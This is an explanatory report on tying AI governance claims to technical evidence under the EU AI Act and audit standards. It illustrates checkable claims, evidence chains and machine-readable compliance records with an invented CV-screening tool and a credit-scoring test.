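# Linking governance claims about AI systems to technical evidence in audits and conformity assessment

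## Governance claims, technical evidence and the assessments that compare them

Organisations that build or sell AI systems make governance claims, which are statements about how they control those systems. They may claim, for example, that people oversee the system, that the data are sound or that somebody has tested for bias. Technical evidence consists of records that come from the system or concern it, such as code, settings, logs, test results, dataset versions and records of training runs. Auditors and other assessors compare the claims with the evidence by following an evidence chain, a set of recorded links from a policy to a requirement, from the requirement to a function in the product, and from that function to the records that show it working.

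Much of the vocabulary comes from the European Union's AI Act. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally. A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as high-risk, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. For each high-risk system, the provider must draw up and keep technical documentation with the contents that Annex IV prescribes.

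In an invented example, a company sells a tool that reads CVs and recommends which applicants an employer should reject. Its policy contains three promises: a recruiter reviews every rejection, the company checks the data for quality, and the company tests the tool for bias. The company is the provider, the employers who buy the tool are deployers, and the tool is high-risk because it is used for hiring.

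If an auditor asks for proof of the first promise and receives the signed oversight policy, the signature proves that management adopted a rule. But the policy would read the same if the software sent rejections overnight with no recruiter at work. The auditor needs evidence that would differ depending on whether a recruiter reviews rejections, such as the setting that holds a rejection until someone opens it, the result of a test in which an engineer tried to send one unreviewed, or log entries that record a reviewer and a time. The other two promises have the same weakness. A data-quality procedure does not show that anyone ran the checks on the dataset behind the model now on sale, and a commitment to bias testing does not show which version the company tested, on which groups, or with what result.

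The policy is still needed because it sets the standard for judging the records. If a log shows that recruiters opened most but not all rejections, they failed to meet a policy that requires them to open every rejection, but they might have met a looser one. A claim can be checked once someone has fixed the policy version, the claim's scope, the records needed, who writes them, and the decision rule, all before anyone looks at the records.

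### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

The table follows the amended wording in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The right-hand column gives a practical reading of each article and is not part of the law.

| Article | What the provider must do | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| 9 Risk management | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life; test against metrics and thresholds set beforehand | Dated risk register; test plan older than the results; decisions on remaining risk |
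| 10 Data | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data, as free of errors as possible; examine them for bias and gaps | Dataset versions; records of origin, labelling and cleaning; results of the bias examination |
| 11 Technical documentation | Draw up the file before sale and keep it current | File versions that match product releases |
| 12 Record-keeping | Build in automatic logging of events | Logging settings; sample logs; tests that events reach the log |
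| 13 Information for deployers | Supply instructions that cover purpose, accuracy, limits, oversight and logs | Instructions for the released version; the test behind each figure |
| 14 Human oversight | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system, and to stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny) | Interface functions and permissions; override and stop tests; records of use |
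| 15 Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level and hold it throughout the system's life | Results per version; fault and attack tests; monitoring data |
| 17 Quality management | Run a quality management system for design, development and testing, in proportion to the provider's size | Written procedures, with records that staff followed them |

These articles do not correspond one-to-one with the three promises. The bias promise has no article of its own. Article 10 requires the provider to examine its data for likely biases and take measures against them, and Article 13 adds performance on specific groups to the instructions "when appropriate", but neither sets a pass mark. The gap is wider for logging. Article 12 lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, and that list includes the identity of the people who verified a result. For a hiring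 tool, the article names purposes, such as monitoring the system in operation, and leaves the choice of fields to the provider. The fictional company could therefore build a reasonable logging function that lacks the one field its own promise depends on, the identity of the recruiter who reviewed a rejection.

Responsibility for oversight is also split between two organisations. Article 14 distinguishes measures that the provider builds into the system from measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out. Here the deployer is the employer, for whom the recruiters work. The provider can show that its tool makes review possible, and perhaps unavoidable, but only records of the employer's use of the tool can show what the recruiters did.

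### Who assesses which system

Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. In some cases it involves a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU state has authorised to do this work. Article 43 determines which assessment procedure applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 43* page reproduces the article as amended.

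Most of the uses listed in Annex III (points 2 to 8) take the internal route, in which the provider assesses itself without a notified body. They include education, employment, credit scoring and law enforcement, so the CV tool is among them. The procedure, set out on the Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* page, is short. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation against the requirements for the system, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation. The last step compares the documentation with what the company actually did. Annex VI does not specify how many records to examine, or require that the examiner be someone other than the author of the file. A self-assessment can therefore be thorough or nearly empty, and knowing that a provider completed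 one is not enough to tell which.

For the biometric systems in point 1 of Annex III, a provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards cited in the EU's Official Journal) or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it has applied the standards only in part, or if it has not applied common specifications that are available. If the Official Journal cites a standard with a restriction, the restricted part also needs outside assessment. For systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or for EU institutions, a market surveillance authority (the public body that enforces the rules for products on sale) replaces the notified body.

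Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and the technical documentation of the particular AI system. The quality management system then remains under surveillance. The section on how auditors and notified bodies test the evidence covers how far the notified body may examine data and models.

AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, lifts and toys follows the assessment procedure of the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. This applies even if the system also falls under Annex III. Since the 2026 amendment, the assessment must also cover the quality management system. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. For a product with high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards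 or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

A substantial modification to the system means that these assessments must be done again. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes an exception for changes that the provider determined and documented in advance. An evidence chain for version one of the CV tool may therefore be of no use in assessing version two.

### Certificates, assurance reports and audits under other laws

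Providers often answer questions about a product with a certificate about the company, usually for ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard covers AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles, risk reviews and internal audits through which an organisation runs its AI work. The certifier examines the organisation and records any unmet requirement as a nonconformity, usually graded minor or major. Certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which appears in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité.

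None of this tests the CV tool. A management system auditor samples processes, and the sample may have come from a different product. Even when the tool is within the certificate's scope, the certifier may have confirmed only that the company has a procedure for testing oversight functions, and not tried to send an unreviewed rejection. The certificate is also not a substitute for the Act's quality management requirement. In its questions and answers on AI standards, the European Commission describes the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 as "not aligned" with that requirement, and gives this as its reason for ordering a separate European standard.

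Accountants offer assurance engagements, in which a practitioner measures a subject against stated criteria and gives a conclusion. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for engagements on matters other than historical financial information. Reasonable assurance requires more work than limited assurance and supports a positive opinion, while limited assurance supports only the statement that nothing came to the practitioner's attention to suggest a material problem. The SOC 2 reports that many software buyers request are a related American form of assurance. A Type 1 report covers the design of controls on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they operated over a period. The difference matters greatly for the claim "a recruiter reviews every rejection", which is about whether the reviews actually happen. The standard SOC 2 criteria concern matters such as security, availability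 and privacy, so a report may leave out recruiter review unless the company has included it among the controls the practitioner tests.

Some laws prescribe their own audits. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has carried out a bias audit within the past year. The audit centres on the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. An auditor could complete the audit for the fictional tool without examining any recruiter reviews or training data labels. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an annual independent audit of their compliance with its obligations. For all of these documents, it helps to read the scope statement before the conclusion.

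### The law in late 2026

The Act's high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the products covered by Annex I. Its recitals attribute the postponement to delays in preparing standards and in establishing national governance and conformity-assessment frameworks, which made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers had expected. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a full copy of the text.

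A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. To rely on the exemption for older systems, a company needs a dated record of what it released and of every design change since. Without this record, it would struggle to show that a CV tool released in 2027 had not changed significantly by 2029.

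The amendment also changed the routes. It moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act, including the requirements in the table, does not apply directly. It put the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, in charge of third-party assessments for certain systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same developer. The Commission must have notified bodies do the testing, and the provider pays for it. Smaller companies may use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and notified bodies must accept it.

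Providers and deployers must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but since July 2026 the text has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level of it. A training attendance list may largely show that an employer met this duty, but it is weak evidence that the employer's recruiters can spot a bad recommendation.

### The standards, and what a presumption of conformity covers

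The harmonised standards for the AI Act are arriving later than the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. It counts one harmonised standard as of October 2026. That standard is EN 18286:2026, on quality management for the purposes of the AI Act, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a standard for organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of digital regulation, records that the standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), from the Spanish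 engineering portal Ingenieros.es, dates the Commission's announcement of the citation to 19 October. A provider that plans to rely on the citation should keep the decision on file, since any restriction on the standard would affect the presumption of conformity.

The rest of the set was still in development in October. In July Portail Qualité listed drafts on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. The risk-management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out to national members for comment only in May. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the drafting process more open. If the technical standards are still missing in December 2027, and no common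 specifications have replaced them, all biometrics providers lose the internal route and must go to a notified body. The CV tool's provider keeps the internal route either way, but without standards or specifications it would have to work out for itself what evidence is adequate.

A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity with the matching legal requirement. The presumption is rebuttable, and according to the European Commission, the burden of disproving conformity lies with public authorities. In its request to the standards bodies, the Commission limited the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Each cited standard has an annex that maps its clauses to the law and shows how far the presumption extends.

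EN 18286 is an awkward case because it covers quality management, which is in Article 17, outside the range named in the request. The 2026 amendment mentions a presumption for the section of the Act that contains Article 17, but in a paragraph about which standards the Commission must order. It is safer to assume that EN 18286 helps only with Article 17 until its mapping annex shows otherwise.

Even then, the provider needs records to prove that it followed the standard. If the fictional company does everything EN 18286 requires, it can make a strong case that it runs a proper quality management system. But it gets no presumption that its data are representative under Article 10 or that people can effectively oversee the tool under Article 14. An authority that wants to know whether a recruiter reviewed last Tuesday's rejections will still need the log.

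## Rewriting a promise so that it can be checked

Two honest people could read the same log and disagree about whether "a recruiter reviews every rejection" is true. They might disagree about whether opening an application for two seconds counts as a review, or whether applicants count as rejected if the tool ranked them so low that nobody ever formally rejected them. It is better to settle these questions before reading the log, because afterwards people know which interpretation favours them.

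Public claims about AI often have this problem. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims from 12 developers of AI models and could directly verify 21% of them using only the information released alongside them. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to what the developer had tested. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* rated 412 claims from model cards (short documents describing a model) and evaluation reports, and found good support for 38.1% of all the claims and 26.3% of the safety claims. Both studies concern claims about models rather than promises about staff and procedures, so they don't measure how often a promise like the CV tool's would fail.

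### The four elements of a checkable claim

Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose a method for rewriting such promises. They developed it for AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending emails or querying databases. A claim is checkable (their word is "auditable") when it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- **The policy and its version.** An auditor can't use a rule adopted in June to judge what recruiters did in May.
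- **The actions and period covered.** For the CV tool, this means which rejections, at which employers, between which dates.
- **The records needed, and who writes each one.** The auditor must be able to obtain them. The writer matters because trust in a record depends on who wrote it and who could have changed it.
- **The decision rule.** This states which findings would support the claim and which would contradict it.

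An auditor can tell that the claim "Our agent is safe" fails this definition without examining any records. A claim that meets the definition can still be impossible to decide if someone has lost a record the auditor needs.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

For a claim that every action followed a policy, the method allows three verdicts. The claim is "contradicted" if the records show that at least one action in scope broke the policy. It is "supported" if every recorded action in scope complied and there is evidence that the records captured all such actions. Otherwise, it is "undecidable", and the auditor must name the missing record.

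The undecidable verdict comes from Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, an earlier framework for judging single actions. They prove that if a policy depends on a field that is missing from every relevant log entry, nobody can determine compliance from the log, however many events it holds. The CV tool's log would have this gap if it left out who reviewed each rejection.

A single exception can contradict a claim about every case. Suppose the employer's mail log shows that a rejection went out on 14 October, and a complete review log contains no earlier review of that application. Then an applicant received an unreviewed rejection, regardless of what happened to the others or what other records are missing. The auditor must establish that the record of the rejection is genuine and that the rejection falls within the claim's scope. The review log must also be complete for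 the relevant period, because the evidence of the violation is a missing entry. If a server failure wiped out that week's entries, a recruiter may well have reviewed the application. The verdict on that rejection is then undecidable, and the auditor should report the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

Support is much harder to establish. Recruiters may have reviewed every rejection in October, or they may have missed one that left no trace in any record the auditor can obtain. The auditor would see identical records in both cases, so a rule that returned "supported" would be wrong in one of them. Zhao and colleagues prove this formally, and it holds even if the auditor has thousands of properly reviewed rejections on file. Support therefore needs evidence that no rejection could have escaped the records. The section on how far logs can be trusted covers the conditions for that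 and Zhao and colleagues' worked case, an email-sending agent.

### What the method takes from assurance engagements

The method adapts the checks that a practitioner makes before agreeing to an assurance engagement. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) lists these preconditions, and Zhao and colleagues rely on two of them: suitable criteria and obtainable evidence.

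Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are complete if they do not omit factors that could reasonably affect the decisions of people who rely on the result. They are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances. The standard also rules out vague descriptions of expectations, so a policy that demanded "meaningful human oversight" without saying what that involves would probably not qualify.

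The practitioner must also expect to be able to obtain the evidence. The IAASB lists reasons it might be unavailable, including a company's retention policy, poor information systems and restrictions the company imposes. If a precondition is missing and the client can't fix it, the practitioner must decline the engagement unless the law requires them to accept it, in which case the report must not refer to the standard.

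In the rewritten claim, the policy and its version are the criteria, the actions and period are the subject matter, and the records are the evidence. Zhao and colleagues put extra weight on who writes each record because AI agents often record their own approvals. The underlying standard is still current, with narrow amendments by IAASB (2026) on using external experts for assurance engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. These could matter to an auditor who brings in a machine-learning specialist.

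Zhao and colleagues leave out three parts of a professional engagement: materiality, sampling and auditor independence. Materiality is how large an error must be before it matters to the people relying on the report. Under their rule, one unreviewed rejection among fifty thousand contradicts the claim, but an accountant might consider it too small to change the conclusion. A company could write a tolerance into its policy, but then it should stop saying "every". Sampling, which a later section covers, matters because auditors rarely examine every case. Without a rule on independence, the person applying the method could work for the company.

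They also say that they have not tested the method, and their worked case uses records created for teaching. They suggest testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields or whole logs, and then counting the correct verdicts and the false findings of violation. Until somebody runs this test, there is no measure of how often two auditors with the same worksheet would agree.

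A similar approach has at least been used in practice. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) also start from financial auditing, and require criteria that let auditors form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can obtain. Several of them work at the auditing firm BABL AI, and they have used the framework for bias audits under New York City's hiring law. Auditors can therefore work this way, although that experience does not measure how often they reach the right answer.

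### The three promises rewritten

The worksheet below applies the method to the fictional CV tool. All the policies, versions and dates are invented. If the findings match neither the "supported" nor the "contradicted" row, the verdict is undecidable.

| | Recruiter review | Data quality | Bias testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise as stated | "A recruiter reviews every rejection." | "We check our data for quality." | "We test the tool for bias." |
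| Policy and version | Oversight policy, version 2: a recruiter opens the application and records a decision before the rejection goes out | Data procedure, version 4: each training dataset passes listed checks for duplicates, missing fields and wrong labels before training starts | Testing policy, version 1: before each release, testers calculate impact ratios by sex and ethnicity on a documented set of CVs |
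| Scope and period | Every rejection emailed to one named employer's applicants, 1–31 October 2026 | The dataset behind the model on sale on 31 October 2026 | Every version released from January to October 2026 |
| Records and writers | Review log (the tool); mail log (the employer's mail server); list of recruiters (the employer's HR department) | Training-run record with dataset version (the training software); check results (the data-checking software) | Release list (the deployment software); test results with the version tested (the provider's test team) |
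| Supported if | Every rejection has an earlier review by a listed recruiter, and no emailed rejection could bypass the mail log | The run record identifies the exact dataset, and that dataset passed every listed check before training | Every release has an earlier test of that exact version, covering every group in the policy |
| Contradicted if | One rejection has no earlier review in a complete review log | The dataset failed a listed check, or complete results show that a check never ran | One release has no earlier test in a complete archive, or its test omitted a group |
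| What the rewrite drops | Other employers and months; rejections by phone; applicants left without an answer | Errors that the listed checks do not look for; data behind any bought-in model | Age, disability and other characteristics; whether the results were good |
| Beyond these records | What the recruiter understood | Whether past hiring decisions used as labels were sound | How the tool will treat applicants at a new employer |

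Rewriting weakened the review claim the most. The original promise covered every customer indefinitely, and the new one covers one employer for one month. It also settles the argument about the two-second glance in the company's favour, because the recruiter only has to open an application and record a decision. A stricter policy could require a written reason for each decision. That would give the auditor more to examine, but still wouldn't show that the recruiter had thought about the tool's recommendation before agreeing with it. Zhao and colleagues accept this limit in their own method, and their verdict also doesn't cover legal responsibility.

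The data claim replaces "quality" with a list of checks. An auditor can test whether the company ran them, but can't tell from the worksheet whether they were the right ones. A dataset with no duplicates or blank fields could still come entirely from engineering jobs, which would make it a poor basis for screening nurses.

In the bias claim, the company promised only to test, so a test that found a severe disparity would support the claim just as well as one that found none. To make a claim about fairness, the company would need to add a threshold and state what happens when a version misses it. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Here the company might have tested the system on a few thousand old CVs from one country, while a customer assumes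 the claim covers its own applicants.

The testing policy also needs more detail for two auditors to calculate the same number. The criteria of Lam and colleagues require a definition of the tool, a description of the dataset and a justified choice of which outcome counts as positive for an applicant. For a hiring tool, that outcome could be an interview or a job offer, and the impact ratios could differ a lot between the two.

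### A function can exist without anyone using it

A promise about oversight can mean that a function exists, that it is switched on, that people use it, or that it achieves its purpose. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. The table uses the recruiter's review as an example.

| Level | What the claim asserts | Evidence that could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Exists | The released version can hold a rejection until a recruiter opens the application | The code, and a test on that version that tries to send an unreviewed rejection |
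| Enabled | The employer had the hold switched on throughout October | Settings from the employer's own installation, with their change history |
| Used | Recruiters reviewed the October rejections | The review log, matched against the mail log |
| Effective | Reviews catch wrong rejections | A trial with planted errors, or a second examination of rejected applications |

Companies often have evidence for one level and make a claim about another. A product demonstration, for example, shows only that the hold exists. A claim at one level can also be false while a claim at a higher level is true. If the hold is switched off, "enabled" is false, but "used" could still be true because recruiters might review every rejection anyway.

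The same levels apply to the other two promises. A company may own a script that checks for duplicate CVs but leave it out of the process that prepares training data. Or it may run the script on every dataset but ignore the warnings. All three claims in the worksheet are about use, not effectiveness.

Existing assessment practice makes similar distinctions. In the assessment step of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016), assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". In a reasonable assurance engagement under ISAE 3000, the practitioner evaluates the design of the relevant controls and checks whether the company has implemented them, which takes more than asking staff. In some cases the practitioner must also test their "operating effectiveness". This phrase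 can mislead people outside the profession, because it usually means in practice that a control ran as designed. A control that requires a recruiter to click "confirm" could pass such a test even if the recruiter confirmed every mistake the tool made.

### Can a company choose a claim that proves nothing?

A company that rewrites a promise can choose a claim so narrow that proving it is trivial. The fictional provider could limit its claim to its most careful customer and its quietest month, pass the check, and advertise "independently verified human oversight". Even Zhao and colleagues' worked case narrows a promise about every external email to a claim about emails with attachments.

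*Audit Me If You Can* (2026), which presents a method for testing language models for fairness, warns that companies might audit only the measures on which they do well. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) study cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying specific claims about AI. They argue that faulty assumptions behind these methods leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead to misplaced trust. A customer could also misplace trust in a worksheet, although it is less technical than these methods.

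New York's law requires bias audits for only some kinds of hiring tool, and the audits are incomplete evaluations of bias. Yet some news coverage described the law as making employers "prove their AI hiring software isn't sexist or racist", according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group.

The best evidence comes from *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026), a study of five audits of software that US crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples. All five audits could pass as compliant with the relevant standard but fell short of its purpose. For instance, the standard's developers intended laboratories to restrict the software's use in light of the failures they observed, but the audits set no such restrictions. At least one court has nevertheless treated compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the software's results.

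Part of the cause was vague wording. A laboratory could meet requirements to "address" or "consider" a subject with little or no testing. A worksheet with a decision rule would help with that. But the auditors also concentrated on the software, although the standard was meant to have them test the wider system of people and procedures around it, and even a precise worksheet could repeat that mistake.

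The reply to the objection is that the worksheet makes the narrowing visible. It puts the original promise beside the rewritten one and lists what the records can't show, so a customer can see that a promise about "every rejection" now covers only one employer's rejections in October. Zhao and colleagues advise companies to write their claims in this form before publishing them and to keep the completed worksheet with each claim.

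That reply holds only if people see the worksheet, and a badge on a website won't include it. Settling the claim before the check also doesn't prevent all cherry-picking, because the company holds the records and can look through them before it proposes a month.

The assurance standard ISAE 3000 has some stronger protections. Criteria that a company designs for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they produce a report that misleads its intended users. A practitioner asked to report on one part of a larger subject may need to consider whether the company is leaving out more important parts with worse results. The practitioner may also consider who selected the criteria, because under the standard an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users were involved. For the CV tool, the employers buying it could help write the claim, and the auditor could choose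 the customer and the month without telling the provider in advance.

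## Building the chain from policy to test record and keeping it current

Once a company has written a claim in checkable form, someone has to connect it to the records. The records often exist, but the policy is in a document store, the risk in a spreadsheet, the function in a code repository and the test result in an engineer's folder. According to *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* (2026), a proposal for linking such records, companies often struggle to prepare for audits because the connections between records are fragmentary and inconsistent, not because they lack documents.

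### The nine links

The chain starts with the policy, the rule that management adopted. The objective states that rule as a measurable outcome. The risk is what could prevent the outcome, and the treatment is the company's decision to avoid, reduce or accept the risk. The control is the specific rule or mechanism that implements the decision, and the product function is the part of the software that carries out the control. The test checks the function, the result records what happened, and the corrective action addresses any failure.

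Each link needs a version, a date, an owner who answers for it, and an identifier that other records can refer to. The table traces the promise made about recruiter review for the CV tool. All its entries are invented, and the dates are in September 2026. The last column shows where each link belongs in the technical documentation, according to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page as worded in May 2026.

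| Link | Entry | Identifier and version | Owner and date | Annex IV point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A recruiter opens the application and records a decision before a rejection goes out | POL-2, version 2 | Head of compliance, 1st | None; keep it with the quality management system |
| Objective | No applicant receives an unreviewed rejection | OBJ-4, version 1 | Product director, 2nd | None, though 2(b) covers design aims |
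| Risk | The tool rejects a suitable applicant and nobody notices | RSK-7, version 3 | Risk manager, 4th | 3 and 5 |
| Treatment | Reduce the risk by holding rejections for review | TRT-7, version 1 | Risk manager, 7th | 5 |
| Control | The tool sends a rejection only after a listed recruiter has recorded a decision | CTL-12, version 2 | Product manager, 9th | 2(e) and 3 |
| Product function | The hold in the mail module | FUN-31, release 3.4 | Engineering lead, 21st | 2(b) and 2(c) |
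| Test | Try to send an unreviewed rejection from the application page, by bulk action and through the programming interface | TST-31, version 2 | Test lead, 14th | 2(g) and 4 |
| Result | The hold stopped two attempts, but the bulk action got through | RES-118, version 1 | Test lead, 23rd | 2(g) |
| Corrective action | Block the bulk route and repeat all three attempts on release 3.4.1 | ACT-9, version 1 | Engineering lead, 23rd | 6, once the product changes |

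The test lead set the pass rule a week before the function was ready. The result is for version 2 of the test and release 3.4 of the product, so it does not carry over to release 3.4.1. The corrective action stays open until that release has a new result.

The chain is easier to maintain if each record refers to the link above it. A policy may eventually have hundreds of test results, and listing them in the policy would mean editing it for each new result. The chain also branches, since one control can reduce several risks and one test can cover several controls.

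Annex IV requires test reports to be dated and signed, but it doesn't require identifiers that connect a report to a risk. It also has no place to record a corrective action that is still open. A provider could fill in every point and still leave a reader unable to tell which test belongs to which promise.

### Reading down and reading up

Tracing a policy down to the test records shows which promises lack evidence. Suppose someone follows the fictional company's data procedure to the data-checking software and finds scripts for duplicates and missing fields, but none for wrong labels. The control for wrong labels is then documented, but no software function carries it out.

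Tracing from the test records up to the policy reveals evidence that supports no promise in the policy. Suppose the test team has calculated impact ratios by age, although the company's policy covers only sex and ethnicity. The test may be left over from an older policy. But if the ratios are poor, the company has evidence of a risk that is missing from its risk register. It should add the risk and decide how to treat it, not delete the result as surplus.

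Someone tracing the chain up from test results to policy should take the list of results from the test software, because a list taken from the chain contains only results that somebody has already linked. The list of claims for tracing down from policy should include promises in contracts and sales material, which may go further than the official policies.

### Adding the Act's requirements

A provider of a high-risk system also has to trace its legal obligations to specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) maps these links in detail. It groups the Act's obligations under 11 requirements, divides these into 48 sub-requirements and attaches 66 verification activities. Each activity has a target (data, model, processes or final product) and a type. The paper uses "test" for an examination of how the system behaves and "control"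 for a safeguard in the organisation's processes, such as documentation or assigned responsibilities.

Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests. All seven activities for human oversight are controls, including one in which the assessor confirms that an operator can take over the system at any time. An assessor could complete that one just by reading a manual. For the CV tool, the chain should include an attempt to override a recommendation and a record of what happened.

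Buscemi and colleagues apply the map to a system that detects cyberattacks on vehicles, which they are studying with the Swedish manufacturer Scania. Some entries describe finished work, such as a test with synthetic attacks, while others describe plans, such as a notice in future vehicles that the AI is active. Every entry in a chain needs a status showing which it is, so that nobody counts a plan as evidence. The numbering is also inconsistent. In the map, M4.3 means model cards and M4.4 means datasheets, but in the Scania table M4.4 means model cards. Software that matched records by number would file a model card as a datasheet.

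### Tables, assurance cases and machine-readable records

The simplest format is a traceability table with a row for each control and columns for the requirement, function, test and result. Almost anyone can read one, and sorting it groups the empty cells together. *Operationally Audit-Ready Dual-Flow Compliance Pipelines for Conformance Matrices* adds a description of the evidence each control needs, identifiers for individual runs, and a status of pass, fail or incomplete. The "incomplete" status stops people from treating a blank cell as a pass. The design has been validated only conceptually, with an illustrative pipeline, so its value in a real audit is unknown. Keeping a table current by hand takes effort, and the table doesn't show why a particular test is enough.

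An assurance case supplies that explanation. Safety engineers use this format to set out a claim, the evidence for it, and the argument that connects them. For the fictional tool, it could read:

- Claim: in release 3.4.1, no rejection email leaves the tool before a listed recruiter records a decision.
- Argument: the tool can send email by three routes, the hold covers all three, and employers cannot switch it off.
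- Evidence: a search of the code for every sending route, three blocked test attempts, and the permission settings.

The argument depends on there being only three routes. A traceability table would show three passed tests but not this assumption. If engineers later added a fourth route, every old test result would still be accurate, but the claim could be false. The main danger is that the person writing the assurance case usually wants it to succeed. A reviewer should look for reasons the argument might fail, which takes time and expertise. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) reports that Momcilovic and colleagues combined assurance cases with structured vocabularies and factsheets to argue that language models are robust, but did not automate the checks.

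Machine-readable records are files with fixed fields that software can write during training or testing. They can contain the exact version without anyone copying it by hand, and an auditor can search thousands of them. They suit things a computer can measure but are a poor way to judge whether a threshold is fair, and most managers won't read them.

The formats work well together. A company could generate the table from records its software writes, and reserve assurance cases for the few claims where a mistake would do the most harm. A small provider with one product could reasonably start with a table.

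### OSCAL and a credit-scoring test

The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is a machine-readable format from NIST. It has separate document types for lists of controls, selections from those lists, descriptions of how a system implements the selected controls, assessment plans, assessment results, and plans for fixing failures. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, requires OSCAL.

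*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts OSCAL for AI by adding 16 properties. Some specify what to measure, the threshold, and whether a failure should stop the process or only produce a warning. Others link the control to its risk, treatment, objective and policy. Three more record the reason for the threshold, the amount of risk the company will accept, and any consultation behind the decision. Together with OSCAL's results and action plans, these properties cover most of the nine links. Cilla Ugarte founded Venturalítica, which develops the software for this approach.

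A compliance officer writes the controls in a policy file, and a developer wraps the training code in a monitoring function that reads the policy file. The software then calculates the metrics, lists the software components in use, and computes a fingerprint of each data file (the section on data explains fingerprints). If a control fails, the software creates a risk entry and an item in the action plan.

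In the main test, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues trained a credit-scoring model on the German Credit dataset, a public set of 1,000 records, and checked five controls.

| Stage | Control | Value | Requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Class balance | 0.429 | Above 0.20 | Pass |
| Before training | Gender ratio | 0.818 | Above 0.80 | Pass |
| Before training | Age ratio | 0.286 | Above 0.50 | Fail |
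| After training | Accuracy | 0.795 | Minimum 0.70 | Pass |
| After training | Gender difference in the model's positive predictions | 0.012 | Below 0.10 | Pass |

With the "block" setting, the age failure would have stopped the training. The team instead trained a model with a correction for gender, which had passed its test. The correction weights each record by P(g) × P(y) / P(g,y), where g is the applicant's gender and y is the outcome. Records therefore count for less if their combination of gender and outcome is more common than it would be if the two were unrelated.

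The age problem remained, and the action plan correctly kept it open. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues say that another round of work would address it before the system went on sale. But neither of the controls after training measures age, so these results can't show whether the model's predictions differ between age groups. Ugarte and colleagues also don't explain why they require only 0.50 for age but 0.80 for gender, although their format has a field for that explanation.

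### Recalculating the gender ratio

Cilla Ugarte and colleagues report a gender ratio of 0.818, which is above the 0.80 threshold. They also report a "positive rate" of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, and give the ratio of these rates as 0.787, which is below the threshold. An auditor would therefore find both a pass and a fail for what looks like the same control.

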